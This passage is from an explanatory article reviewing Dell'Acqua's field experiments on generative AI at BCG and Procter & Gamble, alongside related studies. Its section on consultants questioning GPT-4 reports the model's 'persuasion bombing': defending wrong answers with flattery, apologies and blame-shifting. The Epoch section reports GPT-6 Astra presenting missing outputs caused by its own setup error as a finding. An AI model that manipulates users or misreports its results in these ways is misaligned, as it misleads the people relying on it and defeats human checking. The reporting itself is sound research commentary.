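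BCG's role in the study is another reason for some caution. It employed three of the authors and collected the data, and its consultants decided which answers to the business case were correct. But the case had one right answer, which left little room for favouritism, and GPT-4's marks matched theirs more than 97% of the time. Dell'Acqua and Lakhani led the analysis, although the BCG authors helped with parts of it.

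The researchers noted other limits. More senior managers might respond differently. BCG rewards good work delivered on time and gives no credit for finishing early, so the effects could differ in a call centre that measures the length of calls. BCG also strongly encouraged the consultants to use AI. When people can choose whether to use it, early users tend to be men and people confident with technology, so AI could widen existing gaps in pay or promotion.

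### A second experiment at BCG

Two of the BCG authors, Krayer and Candelon, later worked on an experiment about tasks that consultants do not normally know how to do. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave BCG consultants data science problems in coding, statistics and prediction. They randomly chose which consultants got ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in it. The control group got training in public resources that data scientists commonly use, such as the programming site Stack Overflow. Each consultant received two of the three problems, with 90 minutes for each.

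Consultants with ChatGPT beat the control group by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. These scores are relative to the average of BCG's own data scientists, who worked without AI. Consultants who already knew some coding matched the data scientists on coding and statistics, but all the consultants remained well behind on prediction.

BCG's data scientists had designed these problems with researchers at OpenAI so that ChatGPT could not solve them alone. The brand case was also designed to be too hard for ChatGPT alone, but on these problems AI helped. The most likely reason is that the consultants were much less able to solve them without AI. On the brand case, 84.5% of the consultants were right without AI, so a misleading answer from ChatGPT could make many of them wrong. But most had no coding experience, so on these problems even a flawed program from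 ChatGPT gave them something to work with. Whether a task is outside the frontier therefore depends on the person as well as the AI.

When participants later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, those who had used it did no better than the control group. They were also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, and they tended to overestimate it. This casts some doubt on the common advice that people should find the frontier by using AI, although a few hours of practice may be too little.

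The size of the effects is somewhat uncertain. Wiles and colleagues enrolled 986 consultants, but only 487 submitted work. If different kinds of people dropped out of the two groups, the comparison would no longer be entirely random. One of the authors worked for OpenAI, whose product the experiment tested.

### Is the frontier still jagged?

Nobody appears to have published a retest of the brand case on a newer model. Today's best models would probably solve it, since they can handle much longer assignments. One of Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* tests AI agents on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, which they have to do with ordinary office software. The best model on the company's leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scores 75.5%.

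AI's performance on real work remains uneven. The research group Epoch AI has tried to automate its own jobs, judging AI by the standards it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that in the first round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at tasks that required judgement.

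One of the failures resembles the brand case, in which a wrong conclusion was drawn from real numbers. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. In both cases, a reader would have needed to know how the data was produced to notice the mistake.

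Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people. Some work has already moved inside the frontier, however. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the first round because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that job.

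Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the BCG study, thinks AI's abilities are now uneven in a different way. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he describes the newest models as almost as good as human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with gaps that are no longer a matter of simple errors or invented facts. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was childish. The AI fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but did not detect any of them itself.

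Mercor and Epoch tested AI working alone, and Mollick tried out a single model, but in the BCG study the frontier depends on whether people do better or worse with AI than without it. People may check a more accurate model less, as in the recruiter study, so finding where the frontier is now would require another experiment with a control group.

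## What did his later studies find about working styles and teamwork?

Dell'Acqua and his co-authors wrote three more papers from the BCG experiment, using thousands of recorded exchanges between consultants and GPT-4 as well as interviews with the consultants. Steven Randazzo, a doctoral student at Warwick Business School, is first author of two, and Katherine Kellogg is first author of the third. Dell'Acqua then led a field experiment at Procter & Gamble (P&G) that compared working with AI to working with a human colleague.

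### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

*Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*, by Randazzo, Dell'Acqua and five others, sorts the 244 consultants who had access to GPT-4 for the brand case by how they used it. It is a Harvard Business School working paper from December 2025, according to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI* by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

The researchers looked at whether the consultant or the AI decided what to do at each stage and how to do it. "Cyborgs" chose the steps themselves but let GPT-4 do much of the work, in long exchanges where they questioned its answers and gave it more data. "Centaurs" made both decisions themselves and used GPT-4 for narrow jobs. One asked it how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. "Self-automators" left both decisions to GPT-4, typically by pasting all the material into one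 prompt, and 44% of them accepted the output unchanged.

The table combines results from *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) and *3 ways to use AI*, Walsh's article for MIT Sloan. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Style | Share of consultants | Accuracy | Persuasiveness of the memo | Skills gained, according to the researchers |
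|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | Lower than centaurs | About equal to centaurs | Working with AI |
| Centaur | 14% | Highest | About equal to cyborgs | Knowledge of the subject |
| Self-automator | 27% | Lower than centaurs | Lowest | None |

The consultants chose their own styles, so the styles may not have caused these differences. There were only about 34 centaurs, and they may have been better analysts to begin with, or more suspicious of AI. Four of the paper's authors, including Candelon but not Dell'Acqua, advise companies to encourage the centaur style for high-stakes decisions. That may well be good advice, but testing it would require assigning the styles at random.

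They also write that nobody received different instructions about working with AI. But about half of the 244 had seen the prompting overview in the original experiment, which may have affected the style they chose.

The claims about skill are even weaker because they concern what people learned from a single short task. The second BCG experiment did test consultants without ChatGPT afterwards, and those who had used it did no better than the control group.

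### What happened when consultants questioned the AI

A second working paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, examines exchanges in which some cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its own work and were convinced by its confident defence of a wrong answer. Randazzo and Dell'Acqua wrote it with Kellogg, Lifshitz, Lakhani and Akshita Joshi, a doctoral student at Harvard Business School.

When consultants challenged an answer, GPT-4 typically repeated its conclusion with more statistics. If they persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and assurances about the effort behind the analysis, and later a wider mix of arguments. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and sort the replies into Aristotle's appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. One reply included an apology for the confusion but blamed it on the consultant: "it seems you did not provide any financial data".

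Accounts of the study differ on its size. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. Probably all 244 wrote the prompts and 72 of them tried to check the answers. If only the 72 had written the prompts, each would have written about 60, in a task that took people with AI half an hour on average.

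Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objects that the researchers studied a model from 2023 and doubts that their test has a correct answer. The first objection is more serious, because newer models may respond differently when challenged. The second is weak, because the case was designed to have one right answer. A model asked to justify an answer will usually do so, whether or not the answer is right. The chat records also can't show how many consultants would have found the right brand if GPT-4 had answered more neutrally.

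Lifshitz told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", referring to the practice of having a person check the AI. This goes further than the evidence, which comes from consultants who checked GPT-4 by arguing with it. The researchers themselves recommend checking facts outside the chat or having a separate AI critique the answer.

### Should juniors teach their seniors?

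Companies often rely on young employees to teach older colleagues about new technology. In *Novice Risk Work*, Kellogg, Dell'Acqua and six others argue that this is risky with generative AI.

In July and August 2023, the researchers interviewed 78 junior consultants from the BCG experiment about what problems using AI might cause with managers and how to solve them. According to MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues*, the juniors' answers differed from expert advice in three ways. The juniors showed little understanding of what the technology could do, suggested changing people's habits rather than the system, and thought about individual projects rather than the whole firm and its suppliers. For example, they wanted to train users to check the AI's answers, whereas experts would be more likely to choose a model that links to its sources.

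These interviews show what juniors would recommend, but not what happens when they teach someone. The researchers also compared the juniors with AI experts rather than with the juniors' own managers, who may have known even less. Juniors who teach poorly by expert standards could therefore still be the best teachers available in their office.

### The Procter & Gamble experiment

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked whether AI can give people some of what they get from a colleague: better work, knowledge they lack and a more enjoyable day. The journal version appeared online in June 2026.

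P&G usually develops early product ideas in very small teams of research and development (R&D) and commercial staff. Its executives told the researchers that getting both groups into a meeting was hard, and that cultural differences between them could make the work worse.

The experiment took place in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. The analysis covers 791 of the 826 employees who took part. The other 35 arrived too late or were too senior for random assignment. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from R&D and one from the commercial side, who worked together over Microsoft Teams. If one of them didn't turn up, the other worked alone. This departs slightly from the original assignment but probably biased the results little, since a partner's absence has little to do with the person left behind.

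Participants worked on real problems from their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. Each person or pair came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Those with AI had an hour of training before using a tool built on GPT-4, or GPT-4o in the July workshop. P&G promised to show the best proposals to the heads of the business units. Experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or whether they had used AI. Each proposal received more than three evaluations on average.

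| Measure | Alone, no AI | Pair, no AI | Alone with AI | Pair with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of proposals | 154 | 115 | 155 | 126 |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0 | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
| Proposals in the top 10% | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| Average length in words | 381 | 412 | 886 | 925 |
| Change in positive emotions, in standard deviations | 0 | +0.27 | +0.46 | +0.64 |
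| Change in negative emotions, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.24 |

The zeros mark the comparison group, people who worked alone without AI. In the original scores, quality was about 6% higher for pairs without AI and 10% higher for both groups with AI.

The clearest result is that AI helped people who worked alone. On average, their proposals were at least as good as those of pairs without AI, which is the main reason the researchers call AI a "cybernetic teammate". The proposals were also more than twice as long, which might have influenced the graders, although longer proposals did not score higher among people without AI. The five initial ideas were also better with AI, before anyone had developed them.

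Whether AI helped pairs is much less clear. Pairs with AI scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24). People who already had AI also did not clearly gain from a human partner, since individuals and pairs with AI had almost the same average scores.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues use these figures to estimate how much of AI's benefit comes from replacing a colleague. AI improved individuals' work by 0.37 and pairs' work by 0.15. People in pairs already had a colleague, so the researchers treat the 0.15, about 40% of 0.37, as help with tasks that do not depend on collaboration. They attribute the other 60% to AI replacing some of what a teammate does.

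They call this split indicative, which may overstate the evidence. Based on the p-value, the gain for pairs could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations, so replacing a colleague could account for none of the benefit, all of it, or anything in between. People also use AI differently when they have a partner, so the subtraction might be misleading even with precise figures.

### Exceptional ideas and choosing between them

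P&G cared most about finding the best ideas. Pairs with AI were about 2.6 times as likely as individuals without it to produce a proposal in the top 10%, which the researchers round to "roughly three times". About 19 of the pairs' 126 proposals ranked that high, compared with about 9 of the individuals' 154.

The top-10% result does not show that a company needs both AI and a pair. The difference between pairs with and without AI could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), and the difference between pairs with AI and individuals with AI is borderline (p = 0.06). The researchers also say the result emerged during the study, whereas their preregistration focused on average quality and the mixing of expertise.

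AI users were worse at recognising their best idea. Pairs without AI chose the highest-rated of their five ideas about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. AI users still chose better ideas on average, because their options were better.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues offer several possible reasons. AI tends to approve of ideas that a human partner might dispute. People may also make less effort when they rely on AI, as in his recruiter study, and may understand an idea less well if they did not develop it alone. The researchers also suggest that flattering replies made people more confident in their first ideas. But after submitting their proposals, AI users were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect a place in the top 10%. This result gives the flattery explanation little support, although confidence in a final proposal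 is different from confidence in one idea over another.

### Did AI broaden people's expertise?

Without AI, R&D staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff tended to propose ideas about the market. With AI, this difference disappeared. The researchers conclude that AI helps people think beyond their own specialism.

Proposals from the two departments may look more alike simply because GPT-4 wrote much of the text, even if the people submitting them learned nothing about each other's work. In many of the proposals written with AI, more than three quarters of the sentences came from GPT-4, although some contained none. Proposals written with AI were also more similar to one another in meaning. The researchers leave open whether people gain lasting knowledge or only have use of the AI's knowledge for the day.

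The results for pairs are also harder to interpret than the article's discussion suggests. The discussion describes pairs without AI as producing balanced solutions, but the results section shows their proposals clustering towards either the technical or the commercial end. The researchers think the more influential partner's view may have prevailed. The clusters merged when pairs used AI, but the original split was not very pronounced. The clustering statistic fell from 0.564, just above the common cut-off of 0.555, to 0.482.

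People who did not regularly develop products seemed to gain more from AI than from a partner. Working alone with AI improved their results by 0.32 standard deviations, while working in pairs without AI improved them by only 0.02. The estimate for pairs is very imprecise, though, so a partner could help as much as AI. These occasional developers also showed no sign of gaining more from AI than regular product developers, who improved by 0.43.

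### Emotions and the limits of a one-day workshop

Participants rated their feelings before and after the task. Enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose more among people with AI than among people working alone without it, and anxiety, frustration and distress fell more. Positive feelings also rose more among individuals with AI than among pairs without it.

Participants had signed up for a programme to learn about generative AI, so those who worked without it may have been disappointed, which could partly explain these ratings. The researchers reduced this risk by not telling people about the different groups and by taking the first ratings after assignment, but disappointment could still have grown during the day. It is also hard to predict from one pleasant day with a new tool how people would feel after a year of working mainly with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge this, and also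 that some friction between colleagues may be useful.

Most of the pairs were strangers. Colleagues who have worked together for years know each other's strengths and might gain more from a partner than these pairs did, but they might also resent a change in their routine. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, replacing a familiar partner with a machine made teams perform worse, while at P&G nobody lost an established partner.

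P&G had an interest in the results. Four of the 11 authors work there, and the company's gifts to Harvard's business school between 2023 and 2025 helped fund the Harvard institute. Lakhani was a paid consultant to P&G in 2021 and 2022. The authors say they kept full intellectual independence. The P&G authors arranged access and helped run the experiment, while Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and Lakhani led the analysis. Blind grading and preregistration also limited bias in the main comparisons.

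### What if the AI can act for itself?

At P&G, the AI answered prompts in a chat. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested AI that could also edit the shared work. They randomly assigned 2,234 people from an online research platform to work with another person or with an AI agent. The teams made 11,024 advertisements for a think tank. Both people and agents could send messages, rewrite text, and choose or generate pictures.

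Teams of one human and an AI agent produced 50% more advertisements per worker than teams of two humans. If "worker" means a person, each human-AI team made about three quarters as many advertisements as each human pair. The human-AI teams wrote better text, but the human pairs made better images, which Ju and Aral see as another example of the jagged frontier. When the researchers ran the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team performed similarly overall.

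The agents also changed how people worked. Participants delegated 17% more work to an AI partner than to a human one and made 62% fewer direct edits to the text. They sent more messages about the task and fewer social ones. Those who recognised their partner as an AI delegated more, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

P&G employees got AI in addition to any human partner, while Ju and Aral replaced the human partner with an AI agent. Ju and Aral's comparison is closer to the choice a company faces when it considers using AI instead of a second employee. But the P&G participants were professionals working on their own company's problems, while Ju and Aral's were members of the public making advertisements for an outside organisation. In both studies, work done with AI was more uniform, which could matter to a company that wants many different ideas.

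### His current research and advice to organisations

Dell'Acqua still studies how AI affects knowledge workers, their teams and their organisations. In the P&G article, he and his co-authors ask how the benefits change as people become more skilled with AI, what mix of people and AI works best, and what long-term use does to expertise. They want researchers to run "clinical trials" of AI with companies, by which they mean controlled experiments that measure harms as well as benefits. They received comments on the study at seminars at universities, OpenAI, the OECD and the European Commission.

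They advise companies to reconsider the size and make-up of teams. A firm that wants to save labour might give AI to individuals, and one looking for exceptional ideas might give it to pairs. The first option has better support, at least for a day's work on early product ideas, while the second depends on the uncertain top-10% result.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also recommend investing in people's ability to work with AI and training them to think across departments. Their experiments give little guidance on what to teach. At P&G, only 38% of AI users tried the prompts the researchers supplied, and those who did performed no better than the rest. At BCG, the overview of prompting had mixed results.

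In the recruiter paper, Dell'Acqua advises organisations to design work around their goals and the nature of the task. The HBS AI Institute suggests ways to apply this, such as showing when the AI's recommendation is uncertain or asking people for their own view before they see it. Dell'Acqua's experiment varied the AI's accuracy but did not test either design.
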